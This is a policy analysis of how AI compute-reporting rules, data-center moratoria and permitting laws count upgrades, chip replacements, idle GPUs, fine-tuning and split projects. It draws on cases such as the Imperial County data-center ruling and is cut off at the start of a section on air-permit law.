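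A data center full of unpowered chips might fall outside the bills, because a covered site must be one that "houses and operates" AI infrastructure, and the owner could reasonably say that the site doesn't operate it yet. This would only postpone the duty to report. The site would meet the definition once it began running AI work at scale, whether the owner called the change an opening, an upgrade or a repair. The phrase "at scale" has no numerical definition, which leaves some room for argument about a mostly unpowered site that is running a few test machines.

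If an operator files no report within six months of the due date, the agency could impose a penalty based on the size of the facilities and the length of the delay. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bills set no dollar amount. It contrasts them with a 2024 Senate bill that had no power threshold and would have made reporting voluntary. Both current bills were still in committee in late November, and they will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless their sponsors reintroduce them.

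### Counting imports in Malaysia

Malaysia's planned law would have data centers disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. Chips are imported before they are installed or switched on, so an import count can include chips that go straight into storage. Having both figures would help officials notice this. If a company imported 20,000 chips and its electricity use barely rose, officials would have reason to ask where the chips were.

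Malaysia's trade minister told a newspaper, in a written reply that The Straits Times republished, that the disclosure would apply only to GPUs subject to US export controls. Ministers haven't explained whether operators would also have to declare chips that arrived before the law. If operators don't have to, a company could install chips it already had in stock without adding to the import count, and the change would appear only in its electricity bill. Chips bought from another company inside Malaysia could also be missing from a count of the buyer's imports. A data center that rents space to other companies may not be the importer of the chips in its building. The final text may settle these points.

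### How much capacity is idle

There is good evidence that large companies own chips they can't switch on, but no reliable figure for the total. The term "dark GPUs" is now used for chips that companies have bought but can't power or fully use. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) lists the usual causes as a lack of electricity, unfinished buildings and problems in system design. Chips can arrive long before a site is ready because a new data center and its grid connection can take years.

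The problem predates the current generation of chips. Fortune's *Amazon's datacenter buildout is pushing limits* (2024) describes an internal Amazon document reporting that limits on power transmission in Oregon, Ohio and Virginia sometimes left data centers without enough electricity to operate fully. In autumn 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described chips in inventory "that I can't plug in", as quoted in TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*. He said he was short of "warm shells", buildings ready to power the hardware, not chips.

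The most detailed recent account again concerns Amazon. Internal emails obtained by Business Insider showed that its cloud division expected about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that, according to Singh. Some were going into warehouses until sites had enough power, though IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* cautions that this doesn't show that all the incoming racks are idle. An Amazon spokesperson said the company tracks its finished hardware and called keeping it close to where it will be used "best business practice."

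Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs and can need up to 142 kilowatts. Assuming a rack costs $4 million, $3 billion buys roughly 750 racks, which hold 54,000 GPUs and could need up to about 107 megawatts. Even if they only matched the performance of Nvidia's previous rack, the GB200, they would total at least 1.8 billion TPP. That exceeds 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so one month's deliveries could form a cluster above the old US threshold if Amazon connected them.

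Construction delays make such stocks more likely. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that a third to a half of the US data centers planned for the year were likely to be late or never built. Only 5 of the 12 to 16 gigawatts planned were under construction.

Some widely quoted figures measure a different kind of idleness, in which chips are installed and powered but users have reserved more of them than they need at any given moment. Cast AI, which sells software for managing cloud computing, found average GPU utilization of 5% across tens of thousands of clusters that customers run on the three largest cloud services, according to TechRadar's *Billions are being poured into AI hardware that sits unused*. The highest utilization Cast AI reported was 49%, for one organization's H200s. The company has an interest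 in finding waste, and its customers' clusters are a poor guide to the giant ones used to train leading models. Low utilization matters only to a threshold based on actual electricity use.

Companies can also sell or rent out idle capacity. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, relaying December 2026 reporting by The Information, describes AI companies that rented too much computing power and are now reselling it. Under the 2024 proposal, buying a whole cluster above the threshold would clearly have counted as acquiring one, even if the machines were years old. It is less clear that renting the same cluster for six months would have counted as coming into possession of it, because the proposal didn't define possession.

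None of these sources gives the share of the world's AI chips that lack power. Epoch AI's estimate of more than 15 million H100-equivalents doesn't help. According to The Decoder, it is based on chip sales, using financial reports and analysts' estimates. The total therefore includes chips that have been sold but not installed.

### Known cases of reclassification

There appears to be no documented case of an owner relabelling existing capacity to avoid a duty to report AI computing. Nothing suggests that Amazon stored its racks to avoid reporting them, and power shortages are enough to explain why it did. Malaysian authorities are examining a company called Speedmatrix over export controls, not relabelled capacity.

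The absence of cases is only weak evidence that owners wouldn't try to reclassify capacity as upgrades. The US cluster rule never took effect, the bills that would apply above 50 megawatts haven't become law, and Malaysia has yet to introduce its own. The EU duty is in force, but its threshold is so low that the owner of a large AI site would gain nothing by calling 10,000 extra chips an upgrade. Where reports exist, confidentiality would make it hard for anyone outside government to detect a false description.

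## How additions and replacements are counted

The owner who went from 90,000 to 110,000 H100s had to report under the 2024 proposal because the threshold applied to the whole cluster. If it had applied only to the 20,000 new chips, the owner would not have had to report. A rule about growth has to specify whether it counts the whole cluster or only the new chips, and that choice often matters more than whether the owner calls the work an upgrade.

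### Three counting tests

Suppose a site starts with capacity C and its owner makes additions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. A rule can compare the threshold T with any of three quantities:

- Single-addition test: aₙ > T, where aₙ is the latest addition.
- Look-back test: aₖ + … + aₙ > T, where aₖ is the earliest addition inside a set period, such as three years.
- Total test: C + a₁ + … + aₙ > T.

If the threshold is 20 megawatts and the owner of a 15-megawatt site adds 18 megawatts three times, the single-addition test never triggers reporting, although the site ends up at 69 megawatts. The look-back test triggers reporting at the second addition, when the two additions total 36 megawatts, provided the first still falls inside the window. The total test triggers reporting at the first addition, which brings the site to 33 megawatts.

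The look-back test depends heavily on the length of the window. If the window is one year and the additions come thirteen months apart, each is counted separately, as under the single-addition test. A one-year window with this threshold therefore allows a site to grow by up to 20 megawatts in any twelve months, indefinitely, without a review.

The total test has no such gap, but it can be burdensome. Once a site passes the threshold, every later addition counts, so the owner of the 69-megawatt site would need a review to install one more rack. Drafters can avoid this by exempting very small additions or measuring later growth from a new baseline.

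### Moving the baseline

Moving the baseline after each approval changes the result for the same site. The table shows a case in which all three additions fall inside the look-back window, and it marks each figure above 20 megawatts.

| Addition | Single-addition test | Look-back test, no reset | Look-back test, reset after a full review | Total test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 MW | 18 MW | 18 MW | 33 MW (over) |
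| Second | 18 MW | 36 MW (over) | 36 MW (over) | 51 MW (over) |
| Third | 18 MW | 54 MW (over) | 18 MW | 69 MW (over) |

Resetting the baseline after a full review is defensible, since the regulator has just examined the site and the owner shouldn't have to justify the same megawatts twice. The third addition then needs no review, but a fourth of the same size would. Resetting after any approval is much weaker. If an ordinary building permit for the first 18 megawatts moves the baseline from 15 to 33, the second and third additions also count as only 18 each, so the look-back test no longer adds them together.

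The baseline also determines whether idle capacity counts as growth. Suppose a rule requires a review when a site grows by more than 5,000 H100s. If the regulator counts installed chips, the company with 20,000 running chips and 10,000 idle ones has a baseline of 30,000, so switching on the idle chips adds nothing. If the regulator counts only chips in use, the baseline is 20,000 and switching on the idle chips adds 10,000, enough to trigger a review. Under the installed-chip baseline, the company doesn't need to relabel anything because the idle chips already count as existing capacity.

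### Additions to an existing grid connection

Electricity regulators have had to write this kind of wording because their customers keep asking for more power. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, told the state's Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for large users. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the standards apply to customers who request "a new or expanded interconnection" if the total load at a single site would exceed a threshold. The commission must set that threshold at 75 megawatts unless it finds a lower one necessary. Because a request triggers a test of the site's total load, not just the addition, a 60-megawatt site that asks for 20 more is covered at 80.

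The commission's draft rule of March 2026 counted additions differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) lists three triggers: a new connection of 75 megawatts or more, an expansion that reaches 75 megawatts for the first time, and an addition of 75 megawatts or more to an existing 75-megawatt connection. After a connection first reaches 75 megawatts, the draft measures growth from a new baseline and allows much more of it before another trigger is met.

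Suppose the site that went from 60 to 80 megawatts later requests another 60, and then 60 more. Under the wording of the bill, both requests count because they bring the site to 140 and then 200 megawatts, above the threshold of 75. Under the draft, neither counts if the commission considers them separately, but if it adds them together, the total is 120 and the second request is covered. Greenberg Traurig's wording of the draft's third trigger fits either reading. The commission could defend the draft's narrower scope by noting that the bill says the standards apply "only" to customers above the threshold, which limits whom the standards may cover but doesn't clearly require them to cover everyone above it.

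The commission adopted its final standards on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a nonrefundable fee and gave projects more time to reach the milestones for receiving power. The triggers described above come from the March draft.

The Texas law depends on a request to the utility, so it can miss idle capacity. An owner with a 100-megawatt connection who uses only 60 megawatts can switch on another 40 megawatts of installed racks without making a request.

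The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission of electricity between states, ordered six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose changes. One is PJM, which serves Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) suggests that PJM could define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak of 50 megawatts or more. The customer would also have to connect at more than 69 kilovolts and not share its connection with a power plant.

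The word "new" makes it unclear whether additions count. A data center that has bought electricity for five years isn't a new customer, so on a literal reading it could grow from 40 megawatts to 200 without becoming a large load. FERC probably didn't intend that, since the same order repeatedly discusses "large load additions" and gives growth in demand as the reason for acting. FERC also left PJM free to propose its own definition. But an established customer could defend the literal reading by citing the order's statement that the reforms are prospective and shouldn't disrupt existing commercial arrangements.

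PJM's own proposals deal with growth more directly. Power Magazine reports that in August PJM proposed to define a large load by a cumulative peak of at least 50 megawatts at one electrical site, and to include some affiliated facilities within a mile. FERC rejected most of that plan on October 9. According to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026), the commission found that PJM's scheme for cutting off large users intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. FERC did let PJM start a registry of large loads, which Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* describes as a database in which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site.

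In a filing on November 16, PJM proposed to use the registry as a baseline. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) explains that the registry would record each large load's current service, and that PJM would study any new or increased request. The threshold for additions at a registered site would therefore be zero. PJM would study an 80-megawatt data center's request for 5 more megawatts, whereas the Texas draft would have let the same site request 70 more without a study. A 30-megawatt site that adds 15 megawatts would stay off PJM's registry because its total would still be below 50.

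FERC hasn't yet ruled on the November filing, and PJM has asked for some of the changes to take effect in March 2027. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) says the study requirement applies to any increase above the baseline. That leaves unclear what "current service" means for a site that is entitled to 100 megawatts and draws 60. If the baseline is the entitlement, the owner can switch on 40 megawatts of idle chips without exceeding it. If the baseline is the measured peak, the first extra megawatt is an increase, although the owner may still have no reason to submit a request.

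The wording of New York's pause on data center permits leaves less room for this argument. The governor's order applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more, according to Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A site that runs 40 megawatts of equipment and has another 15 installed but switched off can consume 55. The owner might reply that the site can't consume 55 if its grid connection supplies only 40. Either way, the pause affects only owners who need a new discretionary permit from the state's environmental agency, and switching on existing racks may not require one.

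### Replacing chips without using more power

All of these grid rules are based on megawatts, but an owner can increase a site's computing capacity without using more power. For example, a cluster of 80,000 H100s can do 7.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision. With Epoch AI's allowance for servers and network equipment, it needs about 102 megawatts before cooling. The owner could replace all the H100s with Nvidia's GB300 racks, each of which holds 72 GPUs and can need up to 142 kilowatts.

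The same 102 megawatts can supply 717 of these racks, or 51,624 GPUs. Nvidia rates each GPU at about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 15,000 trillion at 4-bit, both without sparsity.

| Unit | 80,000 H100s | 51,624 GPUs in GB300 racks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 102 MW | 102 MW | None |
| Number of chips | 80,000 | 51,624 | −35% |
| Operations per second, 16-bit | 7.9 × 10^19 | 1.29 × 10^20 | +63% |
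| TPP | 1,270 million | 3,100 million | +144% |

TPP rises more than the 16-bit figure because it uses whichever precision gives the highest score. The new GPU scores 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 at 4-bit precision and 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 at 16-bit, so its TPP is 60,000. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so its score stays at 15,840. The site's capacity has therefore either grown by 63% or more than doubled, depending on which precision matters for the owner's work.

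The swap takes the cluster above the old US threshold at 16-bit precision, so the 2024 proposal would have required the owner to report it, even if the company recorded the swap as routine replacement. Theswap would count as no change under a rule based on power, and as a reduction of more than 28,000 chips under a rule based on the number of chips on site.

A count of purchases or imports would instead show 51,624 new chips, because it is a gross count and doesn't subtract the chips the owner removed. Megawatts can also be counted gross or net. If an owner removes 102 megawatts of old equipment and installs 102 megawatts of new equipment, the gross addition is 102 megawatts and the net addition is zero. If the owner moves the removed H100s to another hall, the company's total capacity grows by the full amount of the new purchase, so the word "replacement" would be accurate for one building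 but misleading for the company.

Replacing racks could indirectly affect whether some rules apply. The GB300 racks use liquid cooling, so a large air-cooled hall with low-power racks could meet the 20-megawatt condition in Senate bill S. 4214 for the first time after a swap, even if its total power stayed the same.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives some idea of how much growth comes from better hardware. OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. This implies that computing power per megawatt rose by about a third each year, compared with the 26% assumed in Epoch AI's guide to AI clusters.

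Chip shipments show the same effect over a shorter period. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful. A regulator who counted chips would have seen most, but not all, of the increase in computing power.

These estimates suggest that megawatts track growth reasonably well for a company that is building new sites, since most of its new computing power comes with new electricity demand. But a megawatt threshold misses all growth at a site that has reached the limit of its grid connection, because the owner can add computing power there only by getting more from the same electricity supply.

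Even units based on operations may not measure everything a newer chip adds. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its index for agents also includes memory and communication between chips, which FLOP/s and TPP leave out. A site could therefore become much better at running agents with only a modest increase in its TPP.

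### Adding later training to earlier training

Additions pose the same problem for AI model thresholds. A developer might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later train it further with another 4 × 10^25. Neither run exceeds the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US executive order, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, usually with specially prepared data and far less computation. The EU's AI Act is clearer. Its threshold of 10^25 applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which, according to an explanatory recital, includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data before deployment. Pistillo and Villalobos still think it's unclear whether every small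 amount of fine-tuning counts.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted large fine-tuning runs only if the original model had already exceeded 10^26 operations. It would not have covered the model in the example, whose original training used 8 × 10^25 operations, even though later training took the total past the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos argue that adding up all the computation used to train and modify a model would be impractical. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and one public library of models contained more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original computation, either in one run or in several runs added together.

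The 15% comes from research on how a language model's error falls as training computation grows. The authors estimate that the error ordinarily varies by about 1%, so they look for a 2% reduction to be confident that the model has become more capable. In their formula, the error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.15. A 2% reduction therefore requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original computation, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. This measures general performance, and they acknowledge that some methods produce large gains on particular tasks with less than 1% more computation.

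Their rule leaves a small gap just below the threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could receive another 1.2 × 10^25, or 13%, without any of it counting, although the total would be 1.02 × 10^26. Repeated small runs can't widen the gap because the 15% limit applies to their sum, so an uncounted total can't exceed 1.15 × 10^26. The authors also say that models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the US threshold under their proposal. That doesn't follow from the rule as stated, since such a model would need additional training of more than five times the original amount to reach 10^26.

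Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. The guidelines treat later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life, even after release, so that provider can't start a new count by calling the work an update.

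Training also has a counterpart to replacing old chips with better ones, called distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can match a conventionally trained model with much less computation. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a case in which distillation saved 60% of the computation, and they recommend that regulators account for reductions of up to about tenfold. A rule that did this would be harder to enforce than one that adds up training runs, because a regulator would have to estimate how much computation the developer would have needed without the larger model.

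## How data center laws treat upgrades, expansions and split projects

A regulator who has decided how to count an addition must still decide whether the law covers that kind of change. In 2026, US legislators, a governor and several city councils drafted pauses on data center building that used different words for work on existing sites, including "upgrading", "expansion" and "modification". These measures stop or delay projects instead of requiring reports, but a reporting rule that applied to growth would need similar words, and it would be just as hard to decide which changes they cover.

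### Upgrading, modification and expansion

The Senate's moratorium bill, S. 4214, is the strictest about existing sites. It would stop the "construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers" until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the local effects of data centers. Calling a large addition an upgrade therefore wouldn't exempt it. An owner might instead call the work "repair" or "maintenance", which the bill doesn't mention.

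The U.S. Senate text doesn't define upgrading, so it is unclear whether replacing a failed server would count. Few people would call installing an identical server an upgrade, because it only restores what was there. But chip makers release new models quickly, so the owner may only be able to buy a faster one. Under a literal reading, installing it would upgrade the data center, because the bill's definition of a data center includes its equipment and server racks. The ban sets no minimum size for an upgrade, so replacing a single server with a faster one could fall under it.

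The conditions for ending the moratorium support a narrow reading of "upgrading". One of them would give affected communities the power to approve or reject the "construction or upgrading" of a data center. If every faster server were an upgrade, a town could veto each one, which the drafters presumably didn't intend. The section heading and the bill's official title refer only to new data centers, which might also suggest that the drafters had larger works in mind. This argument is weaker, because US courts can use a heading to interpret doubtful wording but not to override clear wording, and the word "existing" is clear. A court would probably draw the line somewhere between one server and a whole hall, but the bill offers little guidance on where.

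Under S. 4214, the Secretary of Energy would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, whether or not the facility had changed. The reports would cover energy use and infrastructure needs, but not the number of chips. The Secretary could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, and an inspection could reveal that a "repair" had added capacity. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee in March 2026 and will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

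New York's legislature was more lenient toward existing sites. Its bill would stop the state's environmental agency, for one year, from issuing approvals to data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. According to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, the pause doesn't apply to modifications or renewals of existing approvals, or to large data centers whose construction starts by the day the bill takes effect.

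Here the label could affect whether the agency can approve a project. If the owner of a 70-megawatt data center wants more backup generators, the agency can approve them during the pause as a modification of the site's existing air permit, but not under a new permit. The agency decides which category applies under its own permit rules, so the owner's description isn't decisive, but the law firm's summary mentions no limit on the size of a modification.

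The bill would separately require an existing large data center that adds 20 megawatts or more to pay for a program of energy, water and infrastructure improvements in its host community. As summarized, the test applies to each addition on its own, so an owner who expanded in smaller steps might never have to pay. A 15-megawatt site that adds 18 megawatts isn't an existing large data center before the work, and it's unclear from the summary whether it becomes a "new" one afterwards.

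Governor Hochul's pause, Executive Order 62, covers "construction or expansion" at 50 megawatts or more, but withholds only discretionary state environmental permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* notes that projects needing only local permits may therefore be unaffected. The order also exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A company that trains experimental AI models might argue that its cluster is a research facility, and the law firm doesn't describe a test for primary use.

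The order includes one safeguard against misleading labels. The agency can require applicants to state in writing whether an application relates to the construction or operation of a data center (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). An applicant who asks to fill a wetland or install generators therefore can't avoid the pause simply by leaving the data center out of the description. The order doesn't address permit renewals for projects under construction. Kosek and Lee think the text doesn't extend the pause to renewals, but they warn that the agency could read it more broadly.

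In April 2026, Oklahoma City paused new data centers and expansions through the end of the year. The city council later exempted those using less than 75 megawatts, according to KGOU's *After pausing data center development, OKC city council adds exemptions*, which doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the expansion or the whole site. A 70-megawatt data center adding 10 megawatts would be exempt only if the limit applies to the expansion alone.

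Maine's legislature passed a bill in April that would have suspended construction of data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects* reports that all the state's existing data centers were smaller than that, and that the suspension wouldn't have applied to them. The only project then in development, at the former Loring Air Force Base, could also have gone ahead as long as it stayed under 20 megawatts. It is less clear whether an existing 15-megawatt site could have grown to 25.

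The Maine bill doesn't seem to have taken effect. Governor Janet Mills wanted it to exempt a project in the town of Jay, but legislators had refused. In July, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described New York as the first state to pause data center permits, which would have been wrong if Maine's suspension had been in force.

A dispute in Lowell, Massachusetts, shows that the date of a plan can matter as much as its label. In March 2026, the city council banned data center construction and expansion for 360 days. Markley, which owns the largest data center in the state, sued and reached a settlement that let it continue with expansion plans made before the ban, without having to classify the work as something else, GBH (2026) reports. A court has since paused the expansion in a separate case, one of several legal challenges to the site.

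### New chips in an existing hall

Suppose the owner of a 70-megawatt AI data center installs chips that need another 10 megawatts, enough to power about 6,900 H100s. The hall has empty racks and spare electrical capacity, so the owner needs no new building or permit. The table assumes each measure is in force where the site is located.

| Text | Size limit | Treatment of existing sites | Result for the new chips |
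|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | More than 20 MW, or AI work "at scale" | Bars "upgrading" | Probably barred |
| New York bill | 20 MW | Spares modifications and renewals of approvals; charges for additions of 20 MW or more | Allowed, with no charge |
| Executive Order 62 | 50 MW | Pauses state permits for "expansion" | Allowed, because no state permit is needed |
| Oklahoma City | 75 MW | Pauses expansions, with an exemption below the limit | Exempt if only the addition counts; unclear if the whole site counts |
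| Maine bill | 20 MW | Suspends the building of large data centers | Probably allowed, because nothing is built |

Oklahoma City's law is the hardest to classify. Even if the limit applies to the whole site, now at 80 megawatts, the owner could argue that a data center expands only when its building or grounds get bigger. The city also might not get a chance to object if the owner doesn't have to apply for anything.

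In New York, the owner would gain nothing by calling the new chips an upgrade. The bill and the order both work by withholding permits, so neither affects a change that doesn't need a permit, even if the owner calls it an expansion. S. 4214 applies to the work itself, so it is the only one of the five that clearly covers a change inside an existing hall. But its ban doesn't require the owner to tell anyone about the work, so the government would have to find out through inspections or the Energy Department's quarterly reports.

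### The Imperial County lot merger

The closest real case to reclassification involves a new data center in Imperial County, a rural part of California on the Mexican border. KPBS's *The plan to build a massive data center in Imperial County* (2026) describes a $10 billion project of nearly a million square feet, intended for AI development by a large technology company. It could use almost twice as much electricity as the whole county did in 2024. Court papers describe a 330-megawatt complex, which could run roughly 190,000 to 230,000 H100 chips by Epoch AI's estimates.

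The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires state and local agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before approving it. It generally exempts ministerial approvals, which officials must grant if the applicant meets fixed technical requirements. The developer, Sebastian Rucci, looked for land where the zoning already allowed data centers, so that every approval would be ministerial. He told KPBS that this was "just smart", not sneaky. Although the project would produce computation, he also believed that it qualified for a separate exemption for "advanced manufacturing".

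Rucci first approached the city of Imperial, whose officials disagreed that the project could skip review. In August 2025 he withdrew that proposal and took a larger one to the county, for a site just down the street. County planners agreed with him that the project could skip review. In November they conditionally approved an application to grade the land. In December the county's planning commission considered a lot merger that would combine five parcels and a road into one site of about 75 acres.

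Five of the seven commissioners present voted for the merger, which needed six votes, according to Imperial County (2026). Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, appealed to the county's Board of Supervisors, which approved the merger 4–1 on April 7, 2026. The board's chair, Peggy Price, argued that the merger was only a small part of the project.

County planners called the merger the only step at which the county had discretion over whether the project went ahead, according to KPBS's *Imperial County supervisors clear path for massive data center complex* (2026). But a day after the vote, the county's official notice, *Lot Merger #00191 and vacation of Leimgruber Road* (2026), classified the merger as ministerial, meaning non-discretionary. As an alternative ground for skipping review, the notice placed it in a category called "Minor Alterations in Land Use Limitations".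 "Minor" fairly described redrawing some property lines, but not the complex that the new lines would make possible, for which the same notice listed an electrical substation, battery storage and gas generators.

The City of Imperial sued in December 2025, and its petition described a "serial ministerial approval process". The Sierra Club, an environmental group, brought its own challenge in May 2026. KPBS's *Sierra Club sues Imperial County over approval of massive data center complex* quotes the group's attorney, Kathryn Pettit, who accused the county of breaking the project into small pieces to avoid review, which lawyers call segmentation or piecemealing.

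Judge L. Brooks Anderholt agreed with the challengers in a tentative decision on August 31, writing that the grading, merger, road closure, electrical facilities and water systems "serve one objective", the construction and operation of the data center campus (quoted in KPBS's *Judge preparing to halt massive Imperial County data center, order environmental review*). The final ruling on September 9 affirmed that decision and found that the county had abused its discretion by approving the merger before completing the review required for the whole project. According to KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review* (2026), the county's lawyers never opposed the tentative decision, and the ruling will effectively make planners restart the approval process.

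### How the rule against splitting works

The ruling combines two provisions of California's CEQA Guidelines, the state regulations that implement the act. A joint court filing by the Sierra Club and City of Imperial quotes both. One defines a project as "the whole of an action" that may foreseeably change the physical environment, so an agency has to consider the data center together with the grading and the merger that prepare for it. The other makes the whole project discretionary if its approval has both ministerial and discretionary elements, so one step that involves judgment is enough to require review of the entire project.

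Anderholt found that the grading approval involved discretion, because the county's code allows its engineer to refuse a grading permit, refer the application to the supervisors, or attach conditions that serve the purposes of the grading rules. Since the grading and the merger belonged to the same project, the county couldn't exempt the merger just because it involved only objective criteria. The judge also found enough evidence of possible harm to require a full environmental impact report.

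The developer, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, argued in *Real Parties in Interest's Objections to Tentative Decision* that the grading rules concern only earthworks. An engineer checks, for example, that slopes are safe and that digging stays above the water table. None of the criteria lets the county demand a smaller or quieter data center, or one that uses less water. The company cited a 2020 California Supreme Court decision, under which an approval is discretionary if the agency has authority to shape the project in response to environmental concerns. It added that every permit law lets officials refuse applications that break the rules, so the power to refuse can't be enough to make a permit discretionary.

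The company also objected that the judge had set aside the merger without finding that the merger itself was discretionary. It argued that the whole-project rule determines whether CEQA applies but doesn't give the county new powers. If the law requires the county to approve a merger that meets the criteria, an environmental report can't change the outcome.

The challengers replied that the provision on mixed approvals plainly covered this situation. They also argued that the merger and the road closure were both discretionary, and noted that the state's list of presumptively ministerial approvals deliberately leaves out grading permits. The two sides also disagreed about what the project was. The company said it had cut the gas generators from 132 to 20 before the supervisors voted, but the challengers said the company had neither given credible evidence of the cut nor committed to it. A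 review of the whole project would at least give the county a fixed description to enforce.

The developer's argument about grading is its most important one, because the rule against splitting can only extend a review duty that already exists somewhere in the project. If an appeals court decided that the grading approval, the merger and the road closure were all ministerial, combining them would still not make the project discretionary. In this respect the rule is weaker than a look-back test, which can create a duty that no single addition would. An owner who installs chips in an existing hall without needing any approval is in the same position as a developer whose approvals are all ministerial.

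Rucci said he would ask for a new trial and appeal if the judge refused, but there are no public reports that he has done either. The ruling doesn't bind other California courts because it came from a trial court. A court struck down the county's temporary freeze on data centers in September, but the supervisors unanimously reinstated it in October, according to KPBS's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* (2026). Two of the supervisors also want voters to decide on a ban.

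Opponents of the project worried that Proposition 45, a measure on California's November ballot, could undo their victory by speeding up reviews of projects it classes as essential, including "broadband internet access projects". Supporters said that data centers don't fit the definition, but the measure doesn't explicitly exclude them, as it does nuclear energy and jails. Los Angeles Times' *California's Prop 45 aims to speed construction projects* (2026) found independent legal experts divided before the vote. One of them, Ethan Elkind of UC Berkeley, expected data center owners to claim that their projects qualify and leave the courts to decide.

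### Existing approvals and existing facilities

An owner can also try to use an approval granted for a different project. Near Boulder City, Nevada, the federal Bureau of Land Management allowed a data center on public land after deciding that it was "substantially the same" as a solar plant whose effects the agency had already studied. *Judge halts data center construction on public land* (Solis, 2026) reports that a federal administrative court temporarily revoked the authorization because the agency had probably acted without a proper environmental analysis. The agency had made the comparison itself, so the ruling is mainly a warning to regulators who accept a convenient description.

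California's Class 1 exemption covers minor changes to existing facilities, and it could matter when an owner needs discretionary approval to restart idle capacity. The state's Supreme Court clarified the exemption on June 25, 2026, in *Sunflower Alliance v. Department of Conservation* (summarized in Toch, 2026). According to CP&DR (2026), a California planning publication, the exemption now depends on the nature of the change, not the risk of environmental harm. An owner therefore can't qualify just by showing that a substantial change would be harmless.

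The law firm Hoge Fenton advises owners to check that reactivation, retooling or more intensive use is a negligible change from the facility's "existing or former use". Switching on 10 megawatts of chips that have never run would be hard to call negligible. Restarting a hall that ran at full power last year would be easier to defend, because its former use sets a higher baseline. Replacing old chips with faster ones that draw the same power falls in between. The building's purpose and electricity use would stay the same, and there is no obvious reason for environmental law to treat extra computation as a more intensive use.

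Regulators can't assume that a rule against splitting projects carries over from one statute to another. Mondaq describes a case about a water tunnel planned for California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. The state's water department treated soil testing for the tunnel as separate work, and opponents argued that the Delta Reform Act required it to certify the testing and the tunnel together. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the act's certification requirement didn't include the California Environmental Quality Act's ban on splitting projects, because the two laws have different purposes. An AI reporting law would have yet another purpose, so its drafters would need to write their own rule for combining the stages of a project.

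## Evidence from air permits, where owners could call changes routine

The longest record of owners defending large changes as routine work comes from US air pollution law. The Clean Air Act exempts existing power plants and factories from many of the controls it requires of new ones, but an owner who "modifies" an old plant can lose the exemption. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement don't count as modifications. Pollution controls for a large coal plant can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so owners have had a strong reason to call their changes routine.

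### How New Source Review works

Congress created New Source Review in 1977. It requires owners to get a permit before they start building a large new source of pollution or making a major modification to an existing one. The requirements depend on the local air, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). In areas that meet federal air standards, the owner must use the best available control technology and show that the project won't push pollution over the limits. In areas that don't, the owner must achieve the lowest achievable emission rate and offset any increase with cuts elsewhere in the area.

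For work on an existing plant, the test has up to four steps:

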